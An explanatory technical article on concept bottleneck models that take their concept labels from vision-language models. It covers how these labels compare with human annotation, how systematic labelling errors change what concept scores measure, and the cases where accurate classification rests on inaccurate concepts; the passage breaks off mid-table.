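# Shortcut learning and poor concept quality in concept bottleneck models supervised by vision-language models

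## Concept bottleneck models and supervision by vision-language models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that maps an input to scores for named concepts and predicts the class from those scores. Given a photograph of a bird, it might score "yellow belly" and "black wing", then use only those scores to predict the species. A person can see which concepts produced a prediction and correct a score that looks wrong, which an ordinary image classifier does not allow. Early versions, around 2009, recognised faces and animals, but neural networks that predict the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with deep networks and gave it its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

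Their version learns its concepts from human labels. Since 2022, a family of designs has instead taken the labels or scores from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text together that can estimate how well a phrase fits an image. These VLM-supervised CBMs need no human concept labels, and they often classify nearly as well as ordinary networks. But this accuracy does not show that each concept score still measures the concept it is named after.

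### Concept extractor, final layer and two losses

Koh and colleagues write the model's prediction as f(g(x)), where a concept extractor g turns the image x into scores for k concepts and a final layer f turns those scores into a class. The extractor usually contains a backbone, which is a pretrained network that turns the image into a vector of features, followed by a small layer that computes the concept scores from those features. Converting an existing classifier into a concept bottleneck model only requires resizing one layer to k neurons and adding a training loss that pulls each neuron towards one concept.

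Each training example has an image, a class and concept labels, so training uses two losses. The task loss penalises wrong class predictions, and the concept loss penalises the gap between each concept score and its label. For a yes-or-no concept, the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s into the probability that the concept is present, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

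Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses. Independent training fits the extractor to the concept labels and trains the final layer separately, using the true concept labels as input. At test time, the final layer instead receives predicted scores, which it was not trained on. Sequential training fits the extractor first and then trains the final layer on the extractor's predictions, including its errors. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. A large λ keeps the predicted concepts close to their labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer whose neurons need not correspond to the named concepts.

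On photographs of 200 bird species, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network of the same kind 17.5%. The joint model closes much of the gap with the ordinary network because its concept predictions can shift slightly during training to improve classification. Its concept error was still low, at 3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two. Only about one concept label in ten is positive in this dataset, so a low error rate is easy to achieve, and the F1 score (which balances missed concepts against false alarms) is more informative. It averaged 0.92 for the bottleneck models, against 0.77 when Koh and colleagues tried to predict the same concepts from an ordinary classifier after training it.

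### From one photograph to a class, and back

Suppose the photograph shows an American goldfinch, a yellow bird with black wings, in strong sunlight that makes the wing look pale. The backbone turns the pixels into features, and the concept layer turns the features into a score for each concept. For each species, the final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products. The table uses made-up numbers for three concepts and two species.

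| Concept | Score | Weight for goldfinch | Contribution | Weight for yellow warbler | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| black wing | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| cone-shaped bill | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | | 3.75 |

The model predicts "yellow warbler", and the column of contributions explains why. The yellow belly contributes equally to both birds' scores, so the supposed absence of a black wing determines the prediction. A user who looks at the picture can see that the wing is black. Replacing the black-wing score of −1.0 with 2.0 raises the goldfinch's score to 6.5 and lowers the warbler's to 0.75, which changes the prediction to goldfinch.

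Replacing a predicted concept score with a corrected value is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by taking the correct values from the dataset's labels. Since a bird model's scores have no natural maximum, they set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They corrected related concepts together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept, and they treated a concept as absent if the relevant body part wasn't visible. Accuracy on birds rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. In a second task, grading knee x-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

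Interventions do not always help. A joint x-ray model with a very small λ had concepts that were poorly aligned with the labels, and inserting the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Interventions worked best on independently trained models, whose final layers were trained on true concept values. An intervention shows how the model's prediction depends on a concept score, but it does not show whether changing a bird's wing would change its species.

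### Human concept labels and the datasets that have them

All of this requires concept labels for the training images, and the amount of labelling grows with the number of images times the number of concepts. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), the bird dataset in these experiments, has 11,788 photographs and originally had 312 attributes for each, or nearly 3.7 million judgements. Labelling is more limited in specialist fields. The study that supplied the knee x-rays recorded most of its 18 clinical features only for participants who showed arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers filled in zeros for the other participants. Adding a concept to the vocabulary, the list of text descriptions that names the concepts in the bottleneck, requires another round of labelling over the whole collection.

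Even CUB's labels, usually called expert annotations, each came from a single crowd worker with no expertise in birds, according to the appendix of Koh and colleagues. Workers disagreed over near-synonyms, with some calling a belly red and others calling it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were still present in at least ten species. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, reused these 112 concepts, and the set has become a common reference.

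The vote removes noise, but it also gives every photograph the concept labels of its species, even though females and young birds often look different from adult males and a branch may hide the belly. Because the species determines every concept label, a model that recognised the species by any means could predict all the concepts correctly without using the parts of the image that show the belly or the wing.

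Researchers often use two other datasets alongside CUB. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Debole, Passerini and colleagues used all three to compare VLM-supervised designs with CBMs that learn from human labels.

| Dataset | Images | Concepts in the bottleneck | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | bird photographs | 112, such as bill shape and body colour | name one of 200 species |
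| CelebA | celebrity faces | 39, such as hair colour and eyeglasses | predict the dataset's "gender" label |
| Shapes3d | computer-generated scenes with one object | 42, covering shape, colour, orientation and background | decide whether the object is a red pill |

CelebA has manual labels for 40 attributes, one of which serves as the class and the other 39 as concepts. Shapes3d has the cleanest reference labels of the three datasets because its concept values come from the program that drew each scene.

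### Replacing the annotator in three steps

Building a VLM-supervised CBM starts with a vocabulary of concepts. Designers can write it by hand, but most collect it automatically from a knowledge base or a large language model, which they prompt with each class name for features that should help recognise it. The VLM then scores or labels the images for each concept, and some designs also train a concept extractor on its output. The last step fits the final layer to the human class labels, usually with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero to keep each explanation short.

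The VLM in most of these systems is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. In each training batch of N pairs, the encoders learn to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and to lower it for the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

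cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To score "yellow belly" on a photograph, one encodes the phrase and the photograph and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The score measures how well the whole picture fits the text, and CLIP's training contains no separate check of belly colour. The score is also hard to interpret because, as Bénard, Arfib and colleagues point out in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), it may vary only between about 0.1 and 0.3 for a given concept and dataset. A score of 0.25 may therefore be a strong yes for one concept and middling for another.

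### Four designs from 2022 to 2024

Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed post-hoc CBM to convert an existing network into a CBM. Each concept becomes a direction in the backbone's feature space, and an image's concept score is the length of its projection onto that direction. To find a direction from labelled examples, the researchers took 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, fitted a linear boundary between the two groups and used the vector perpendicular to it. Alternatively, if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder can produce the direction from the concept's name. For this version, they took the vocabulary from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph with entries such as "a cat has whiskers". Only the CLIP version is a VLM-supervised CBM, and their experiment on CUB used the human labels instead. They also warned that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts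 such as the blue-whitish veil of a skin lesion.

With CLIP concepts, the model reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 70.1% for the original network. A hybrid variant reached 69.1% by adding a second predictor that uses the image features directly. Because this predictor bypasses the bottleneck, the concept scores no longer account for the whole prediction.

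LaBo also uses CLIP similarity directly and focuses on choosing the concept vocabulary. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used the language model GPT-3 to write 500 sentences about each class, then split them into shorter phrases and deleted the class names. A selection procedure then picks a fixed number of phrases per class, favouring phrases that CLIP associates with few classes and a varied set over near-repeats. The concept score is the dot product of the image vector and the phrase vector, with no further training, and a linear layer learns how strongly each phrase counts for each class. Over eleven datasets, LaBo averaged 63.4% with one training image per class, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image features. With all the training data, the linear classifier did better, at 87.4% against LaBo's 85.7%. The selection rule favours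 phrases that separate classes according to CLIP, whether or not they describe something visible in the picture.

Neither design learns its own concept extractor, and both have to run CLIP on every new image. Debole and colleagues treat the two as equivalent when CLIP supplies the concepts.

Label-free CBM removes that dependence at prediction time. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list the most important features of each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories that contain it. They then discarded phrases that were longer than 30 characters, too close in meaning to a class name or another concept, or not a good match for any training image according to CLIP. For CUB, they used only the question about important features and ended up with 211 concepts.

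Next they computed CLIP's similarity score for every training image and concept, and trained a linear layer on top of any chosen backbone to reproduce the pattern of scores. For one concept, let q be the list of the layer's outputs over all training images and p the list of CLIP's scores. Training rescales both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubes every entry and maximises the cosine similarity between the results. Cubing gives most of the weight to images on which the concept scores very high or very low. After training, they removed concepts whose similarity on held-out images was below 0.45. The researchers describe this filter as keeping the concepts truthful, but it compares the layer's outputs only with CLIP's scores and uses no human labels.

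The final layer keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. On CUB, the model reached 74.3% accuracy, close to the standard network's 76.7%. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday objects with over a million training images, it reached 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier CBM had worked at ImageNet's scale.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP's graded similarities with yes-or-no labels from an object detector, *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Grounding DINO takes an image and a text, and returns boxes around parts of the image, each with the phrase it matches and a confidence value, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of object types as conventional detectors are. Like Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM gathers candidate concepts from a language model. It then runs the detector on each training image with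 the candidates for that image's class. A concept gets the label 1 if a box for it exceeds a confidence threshold and 0 otherwise. VLG-CBM drops concepts that never receive a box, which should remove entries that no picture can show, such as "loud music" in Label-free CBM.

These labels then train a concept layer with the ordinary concept loss. Some training examples are cropped to a single box, with only that box's concept marked as present, so that the layer has less background to learn from. The detector checks only for concepts on the list for the image's own class, so a concept found only on another class's list is labeled 0 even when it is visible. The concept labels therefore carry information about the class.

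| Design | Usual source of the vocabulary | What the VLM supplies | Concept score for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM with CLIP | ConceptNet | a text vector per concept | CLIP similarity |
| LaBo | GPT-3 phrases, after selection | a text vector per concept | CLIP similarity |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 phrases, after filtering | similarity scores for the training images | output of a layer that imitates CLIP |
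| VLG-CBM | language-model phrases that the detector finds | yes-or-no labels and boxes | output of a layer that learned from those labels |

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most later designs change one part of this scheme. Bénard and colleagues replace the linear final layer with a sparse sum of simple curves, most of them functions of a single concept score, arguing that a class rarely depends linearly on its concepts. They also rescale each CLIP score to run from 0 to 1 over the training images, so that high scores are easy to recognise. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) keeps the post-hoc approach and expresses an image's features as a combination of a few concepts. It improved on LaBo's accuracy across eleven datasets. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticises Label-free CBM for working at a single level of abstraction, and arranges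 its own concepts in a hierarchy. It also describes a spatially aware variant of Label-free CBM that additionally predicts where in the image each concept occurs.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds the bottleneck without human concept labels or a VLM to annotate the images. It is not VLM-supervised, but it shares the main difficulty of methods that are, because no person checks whether the names it attaches to scores fit.

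### A correct class and a truthful name

A CBM is meant to predict the right class using concepts that match their names. Task accuracy, the share of correct classes or a similar score, measures how well it predicts the class. Concept accuracy, the match between concept scores and expert annotation, is the most basic test of whether the concepts match their names. The model of Koh and colleagues is trained on human labels for both classes and concepts, whereas a VLM-supervised CBM has human labels only for the classes. Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM fit their concepts to another model's output, so a perfect fit would also reproduce that model's errors, and LaBo has no concept loss at all. Debole and colleagues observe that most work on these designs has concentrated on task accuracy, with little attention to concept quality. According to *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model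 can predict accurately even when its concept activations do not represent their assigned meanings.

This difference matters when a user corrects a concept score. In the goldfinch example, suppose that the score for "black wing" actually tracked dark foliage behind the bird, and that goldfinches in the training photographs usually sat in front of dark foliage. Most predictions would still be right, and the explanation would still list "black wing" with a positive weight. But a user who corrected the score would enter a fact about the wing, while the final layer's weight for that score was learned from the background. Koh and colleagues concluded more generally that there is no reason to expect interventions on a model with low concept accuracy to give meaningful results.

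## How machine-made concept labels differ from human labels

A VLM-supervised CBM learns its concepts from labels that no person has checked. The harm depends on how often the labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. Researchers can measure both on datasets that also have expert annotation, such as CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d.

### Three VLMs on three datasets

Debole and colleagues labelled the training images of these datasets with three VLMs (CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3) and compared the results with the human labels. They used each dataset's own concept vocabulary, so every machine label had a human counterpart. They asked LLaVA-Phi3, a compact chat model that accepts images, a yes-or-no question about each concept in each picture.

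They measured agreement by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the VLM's positive labels that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of the human positive labels that the VLM also gives. If a VLM marks "black wing" on ten photographs, eight of them correctly, and misses it on another eight, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. Plain accuracy would again overrate a VLM that always answered "no". The figures below are macro averages, which weight rare and common concepts equally.

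| VLM | Shapes3d (precision / recall) | CelebA (precision / recall) | CUB (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No VLM is the best labeler on every dataset, and the same VLM can label one dataset much more accurately than another. Grounding DINO matches the human labels almost perfectly on CUB, but more than four in five of its positive labels on Shapes3d are wrong.

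CLIP produces similarities instead of yes-or-no answers, so Debole and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, for each concept to turn CLIP's image features into a yes or a no. Label-free CBM and LaBo have no such step. The CLIP row therefore shows what a trained classifier can extract from CLIP's features, and the raw similarities may well agree less with human labels.

The lowest figures are close to chance. Every Shapes3d picture has exactly five true concepts out of 42: one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape. Labels assigned at random would have an average precision of about 5/42, or 0.12, and LLaVA reached 0.13. Grounding DINO reached a recall of 0.64 by marking too many concepts. It found about three of the five true concepts in each picture, but at a precision of 0.18 that means it marked roughly 18.

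Debole and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences between datasets, but they tested neither. A VLM may label a concept well if its training data contained close matches to the description, as is likely for "eyeglasses" or hair colours. It may also do better on images that resemble its training images. They consider the second reason more plausible for Shapes3d, since any large VLM's training data probably included ordinary colours and shapes, but computer-drawn scenes differ from most pictures on the internet.

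Some of the disagreement between VLM and human labels on Shapes3d and CelebA may also come from vague concept wording, and a better VLM would not remove that part. The Shapes3d vocabulary has eight sizes, including "slightly big object" and "very big object", and a single picture does not show where one ends and the next begins. It also separates "lime" from "green" and "azure" from "blue". CelebA's concepts include "attractive", "big nose" and "young", which people disagree about too.

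### CLIP scores for concepts that experts chose

Earlier work had found that CLIP's raw image-text similarity scores agreed poorly with human labels. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on expert-defined concepts from three datasets. Concept accuracy was 58.85% on RIVAL, a set of everyday images with 18 concepts, and 49.02% on AwA2 (Animals with Attributes), which has 85 concepts. On CUB with all 312 original attributes, it was only 24.43%, even though a classifier that used the same scores named the right species for about 76% of the birds.

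The CUB figure is hard to interpret on its own. Most attributes are absent from any given bird, so if concept accuracy is simply the share of correct labels, always answering "no" would easily beat CLIP. The low score may depend as much on the cut-off between "yes" and "no" as on what CLIP can detect.

CLIP detects a bird's main colour and attributes it to the other body parts. For one orange and black bird, it gave its highest scores to an orange bill, upper tail, throat, breast and forehead, all between 0.27 and 0.30. For a yellow bird, it gave its highest scores to a yellow throat, upper tail, bill and under tail. On AwA2, its top concepts for a chimpanzee included hooves, tusks and horns, with scores almost identical to those of concepts that do apply.

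Selvaraj and colleagues explain this by how CLIP handles text. CLIP is good at matching a picture to a phrase that names an object, but when the phrase contains only an attribute, it often fails to attach the attribute to the right part. As a result, "orange wing" scores well on any picture with a lot of orange and a wing somewhere in it.

A VLM trained for the relevant field does not necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers tested PLIP, a CLIP-style model for pathology, on images of white blood cells with 31 attributes that experts use in diagnosis. The PLIP-based bottleneck predicted the attributes with 42.56% accuracy, compared with 66.11% for a network without a bottleneck.

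### Why agreement on CUB may look too good

Grounding DINO and LLaVA agree with human labels better on CUB than on faces or simple shapes, even though CUB's attributes are fine details of small body parts and CUB was the hardest of the three datasets for CLIP in 2024. Debole and colleagues' explanations partly explain this, because CUB contains ordinary photographs. The way they produced the labels may also have helped.

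The prompt for LLaVA consists of "This is an image of", the name of the picture's class, and then a question about whether the image contains the concept. For a goldfinch, LLaVA reads "American goldfinch" before the question about a black wing. Its training text may well have described goldfinches, so it could label the wing correctly from the species name alone, even if leaves hid the wing in the picture.

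Debole and colleagues did not repeat the labelling without the class name, so this effect is inferred from the prompt, and their results cannot be used to estimate its size. A direct test would remove the name, or replace it with another species' name, and count how many answers change. For example, the name would be determining the label if "black wing" changed from yes to no when the prompt for a goldfinch photograph named an all-yellow bird instead.

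The three datasets differ in how much the class name reveals about the concepts. A bird's species determines most of its typical colours and shapes. CelebA's class is the "gender" label, which is informative about "mustache" and "wearing lipstick" but not about "oval face". In Shapes3d, the class is only whether the object is a red pill, which reveals nothing about the floor, the wall or the size. LLaVA's precision falls in the same order, from 0.92 on the bird dataset to 0.69 on CelebA and 0.13 on Shapes3d. This fits the inference, but it fits the contrast between photographs and computer drawings equally well.

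LLaVA's recall of 0.66 on CUB shows that it did not get every answer from the class name. The way unclear answers were handled may have lowered this figure. When LLaVA gave neither a clear yes nor a clear no, the researchers added a sentence asking for a final answer, and if the answer was still unclear, they recorded the concept as absent. If the concept was in fact present, an answer that stayed unclear therefore counted as a miss.

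The human labels on CUB can also raise the agreement figure. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph the majority labels of its species and kept 112 attributes. Debole and colleagues also use 112, which suggests they used the same set, although they do not state whether their labels were replaced with species majorities. If they were, the reference labels do not reflect differences between photographs of the same species.

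Suppose ten photographs show one species, six of them males with a black crown and four of them females without one. The majority vote marks "black crown" as present in all ten. A VLM that answers from the species name also marks all ten, which gives it perfect precision and recall. A VLM that correctly reports each photograph marks only the six males, so its recall is 0.6. If only four of the ten birds had a black crown, the vote would mark the concept as absent in every photograph, and all four correct reports would count as false positives. A VLM can therefore agree more closely with these labels by recognising the species than by accurately describing each bird.

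Grounding DINO receives no sentence about the class, but VLG-CBM has it look only for concepts listed for the image's class. Debole and colleagues do not describe which phrases they gave the detector for each image. If they followed that procedure and built each species' list from the human labels, nearly every phrase the detector could mark would have been correct regardless of what it detected. A precision of 0.97 would then be weak evidence that the detector is accurate. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat the CUB result as evidence that Grounding DINO can replace a human annotator on new images whose class is unknown.

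### Newer VLMs and newer judges

CLIP dates from 2021 and Grounding DINO from 2023, so their errors are a poor guide to what current VLMs can do. Debole and colleagues thought larger models such as Llama-vision 3.2 might produce better labels, but noted that designers of VLM-supervised CBMs rarely use them because of the computation they require.

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares automatic and manual labels for a model that looks for defects. The two agreed 91.3% of the time on a sample of 400 images. For one category, hazelnuts, the paper compares every automatic label with a manual one.

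| Hazelnut concepts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of normal nuts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Concepts of defects | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The VLM's labels for defects, the concepts that matter most in a defect detector, had an accuracy of 0.92. However, nearly three in ten positive labels were wrong, and the VLM missed a similar share of the real cases. Label quality also varied widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.28 for recall. It was worst for diffuse features such as "uneven tone", which the study describes as hard for a VLM to label and somewhat arbitrary even for an expert.

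Other recent work uses a VLM in place of the human reference. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) measures recall using GPT-4o's labels of which concepts appear in an image as the ground truth. *PriCBMs* (2026) uses three VLMs (GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-Opus-5) to rate each concept on a five-point scale for correctness, visual grounding and specificity. Using three VLMs reduces the influence of any single one, but their ratings cannot reveal mistakes they share with the VLM that made the labels, and they do not measure agreement with people.

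So neither the results for older VLMs nor a high rating from a leading 2026 model shows how that model would label CUB or CelebA. In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) still treat a VLM's individual labels as unreliable, but they consider the overall arrangement of images in its feature space informative.

### Concepts that no picture can show

Debole and colleagues gave every VLM the human vocabulary, which removes a source of error present in normal use. Vocabularies written by language models include some phrases for things no image could show. The examples below come from the CUB vocabularies of three published designs, after each design's own filtering.

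| Design | Irrelevant to the birds | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | "a Mohs hardness of 10" | "loud, rasping voice" |
| LaBo | "adds color and life to our forests" | "song is a trill" |
| VLG-CBM | "a trackpad or mouse" | "a loud caw" |

The language model causes these faults because it answers from text. When asked what helps to recognise a crow, it may reasonably mention the call, since a birdwatcher would use it. The question doesn't limit answers to features visible in a still photograph.

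The filters do not catch phrases about sound because they rely on the same VLMs as the labels. Captions of singing birds mention songs, so CLIP can rate an image of a songbird as very similar to a phrase about its song, and the phrase then passes Label-free CBM's filter. LaBo's selection favors phrases that separate the classes, and a description of a call can do that. VLG-CBM keeps only concepts for which Grounding DINO draws a box, so Grounding DINO must have drawn at least one for "a loud caw", presumably around a bird.

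Since the model receives only pixels, its score for a non-visual concept such as "a loud caw" has to depend on visible features that go with cawing birds, perhaps black plumage or the overall look of a crow. The final layer can use that information, and the explanation then lists a sound as a reason for the prediction. A user cannot correct the score by inspecting the photograph, because it does not show whether the bird has a loud caw. The user would first have to identify the species, which is what the model was supposed to do.

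Agreement measures cannot assess these concepts, because no dataset has human labels for them. Selvaraj and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer a short vocabulary from experts, who can ensure that every concept is visible. But automatic vocabularies are still common. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) starts from phrases written by GPT-3, and adds a measure that counts a prediction as a success only if the class is right and the concepts behind it meet three quality criteria.

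### Random errors and consistent errors

Precision and recall count wrong labels, but the same number of errors can do more or less damage depending on whether they follow a pattern. An annotator who sometimes presses the wrong key makes errors that are unrelated to the image. A VLM that marks "clouds" whenever it detects sky makes the same error on every clear sky, and a model trained on its labels can learn that rule. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) worked out when label errors change the concept a model learns. They also studied a separate problem in CBMs that learn concepts from another labelled dataset, where a concept can look different than it does in the task's images.

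Their argument treats the concept layer as a generalized linear model, a weighted sum of features followed by a fixed function. For one concept, let z be the list of the backbone's features for an image and p the layer's prediction. The backbone stays unchanged, and training adjusts only the layer's weights to reduce the average loss. For the usual pairings of function and loss, the slope of that loss with respect to the weights is proportional to

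average of (p − label) × z

with one value for each feature. This covers the usual concept loss for yes-or-no concepts and a plain weighted sum with the squared error. The loss has a single valley, so the weights are the best possible ones when every slope is zero.

Let v be the VLM's label for an image and t the true one. Training on the VLM's labels ends when the average of (p − v) × z is zero. To find out whether the same weights would also be best for the true labels, one calculates the slope with t in place of v and splits it into two parts:

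average of (p − t) × z = average of (p − v) × z + average of (v − t) × z

Training has already made the first term on the right zero, which leaves the average product of the label error, v − t, and each feature. If this average is zero for every feature, the VLM's labels lead to the same weights as the true labels. This happens if there are no errors, or if positive and negative errors balance out across the images for each feature. If the errors tend to occur when a certain feature is high, they don't balance, and training shifts that feature's weight.

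The result holds exactly when the backbone is fixed, the concept layer is linear, and training uses one of the standard losses without a penalty term. Label-free CBM uses a different loss, the cubed cosine similarity, so the argument suggests the same result for that design but doesn't prove it.

An invented example shows the difference. It has 400 pictures, 100 for each of the four combinations of two features, with or without cloud texture and with or without blue sky. Each feature is +1 if present and −1 if not. The layer scores the concept "clouds" as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, and is trained to minimize squared error. With true labels, it learns a weight of 0.5 for cloud texture and 0 for blue sky, which gives a score of 1 to every picture with clouds and 0 to the rest.

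Two sets of VLM labels each contain 100 errors. In one set, the errors are random and affect 25 pictures of each kind. In the other, the VLM marks "clouds" on all 100 pictures of clear blue sky and makes no other mistakes.

| Picture | True label | Learned score, random errors | Learned score, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| clouds and blue sky | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| clouds, no blue sky | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
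| blue sky, no clouds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With random errors, the weight for sky stays at 0, and a cut-off of 0.5 recovers every true label. With consistent errors, both features get a weight of 0.25, so the score depends equally on clouds and sky, and an empty blue sky scores as high as a grey overcast one. More pictures would not help, because the VLM would repeat its mistake on every new clear sky.

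In this example, even random errors pull all scores towards the middle, because an error can only turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. This shrinks the weight for cloud texture from 0.5 to 0.25. The errors don't balance for that feature, so the condition above isn't fully met, but the scores still rank the pictures correctly and the concept keeps its meaning.

VLMs rely on many misleading cues when they label concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a VLM that marks "boat" whenever it detects the texture of water. CLIP also tends to respond to words written in an image, and *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that training on CLIP's labels can pass this bias on to a backbone that did not have it. The risk of reproducing CLIP's errors is probably greatest when the backbone is CLIP itself, because the concept layer receives the same features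 that produced those errors and can reproduce them almost exactly.

### Measuring consistent errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the condition in two parts, the average size of each concept's label errors and the correlation between those errors and the backbone's features. For each concept and feature, they take the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between the label errors and the feature's values over all images. A value near 0 means that the errors are unrelated to that feature, and a value near 1 means that they follow it closely. The researchers consider a concept problematic only if its errors are both large and correlated with the features.

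In the cloud example, the consistent errors have a correlation of 0.58 with the sky feature, and the random errors have none. But the random errors have an absolute correlation of 0.5 with the cloud feature, because they pull the scores towards the middle. A high correlation therefore needs further checking when the feature represents the concept itself.

The researchers tested the measure on Elements, a synthetic dataset of geometric objects, such as a red striped square, that differ in colour, shape and texture. Because a program generated the images, the true concepts are known. They trained concept layers on labels from several VLMs and, for comparison, on the true labels with 25% randomly changed.

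| Source of the training labels | Accuracy of the learned concepts against the true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 |

The layer trained on labels with random errors learned the concepts almost perfectly, even though a quarter of those labels were wrong. The layers trained on CLIP and DINOv3 labels did far worse. Grounding DINO's score of 0.85 is weaker evidence of label quality than it seems. The researchers found that the detector struggled to give positive labels, and because each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, a labeller can be right most of the time by marking concepts absent.

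The errors of all three VLMs correlated with the backbone's features, while random errors showed almost no correlation. Averaged over the concepts, the correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the best of the three by this criterion, but the gaps are small. DINOv3 scores slightly worse than CLIP even though its labels led to slightly better concepts, so the measure is better for detecting a problem than for ranking models with similar scores. Performance also varied by concept, and Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" without error. The researchers attribute its failures to the difference between natural photographs and shapes on a white background, much as Debole and colleagues explained the poor labels on Shapes3d.

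Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the direction of each learned concept in feature space with the direction learned from true labels. For the layer with random errors, the cosine similarity was only 0.02, no better than the 0.05 for CLIP's labels, even though the layer's concepts were 98% accurate. This may be because quite different weights can produce the same answers when many features carry the same information. A low similarity does not by itself show that a concept is wrong.

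On CUB, they examined the first 50 concepts and treated the human attribute labels as correct. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO again correlated significantly with many backbone features. After they changed 40% of the human labels at random, only about as many correlations appeared as chance would produce. The pattern is therefore not limited to synthetic images, though the human labels may contribute to it. If the human labels were assigned by species, a VLM that correctly reports no black crown on a female bird is counted as wrong, and the same happens for every female, so the errors look systematic. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments in the same work test random concepts and do not measure label errors.

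Both parts of the measure require true concept labels, which most users of VLM-supervised CBMs don't have. A user could still annotate a sample of images and calculate the correlations on it, but might miss errors that affect rare kinds of images.

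## Accurate classification from inaccurate concepts

Consistent label errors can change what a concept score measures, but the resulting model may still classify well. Debole and colleagues compared class predictions and concept scores in four VLM-supervised CBMs and one CBM trained on human concept labels.

### Five models with the same vocabulary

Three of the models are the published designs LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. The fourth is a simple baseline that Debole and colleagues built by training a concept extractor on LLaVA-Phi3's labels and then fitting a linear final layer. The fifth, the expert-supervised CBM, shows what a model can achieve with the same concepts when people supply the labels.

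The models also differ in their backbones. ResNet-18 in the table below is a fairly small image network.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Backbone on Shapes3d and CelebA | Backbone on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-supervised CBM | people | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| LLaVA baseline | LLaVA-Phi3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
| LaBo | CLIP | CLIP | CLIP |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | CLIP's image encoder | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |
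| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | CLIP's image encoder | ResNet-18 trained on CUB |

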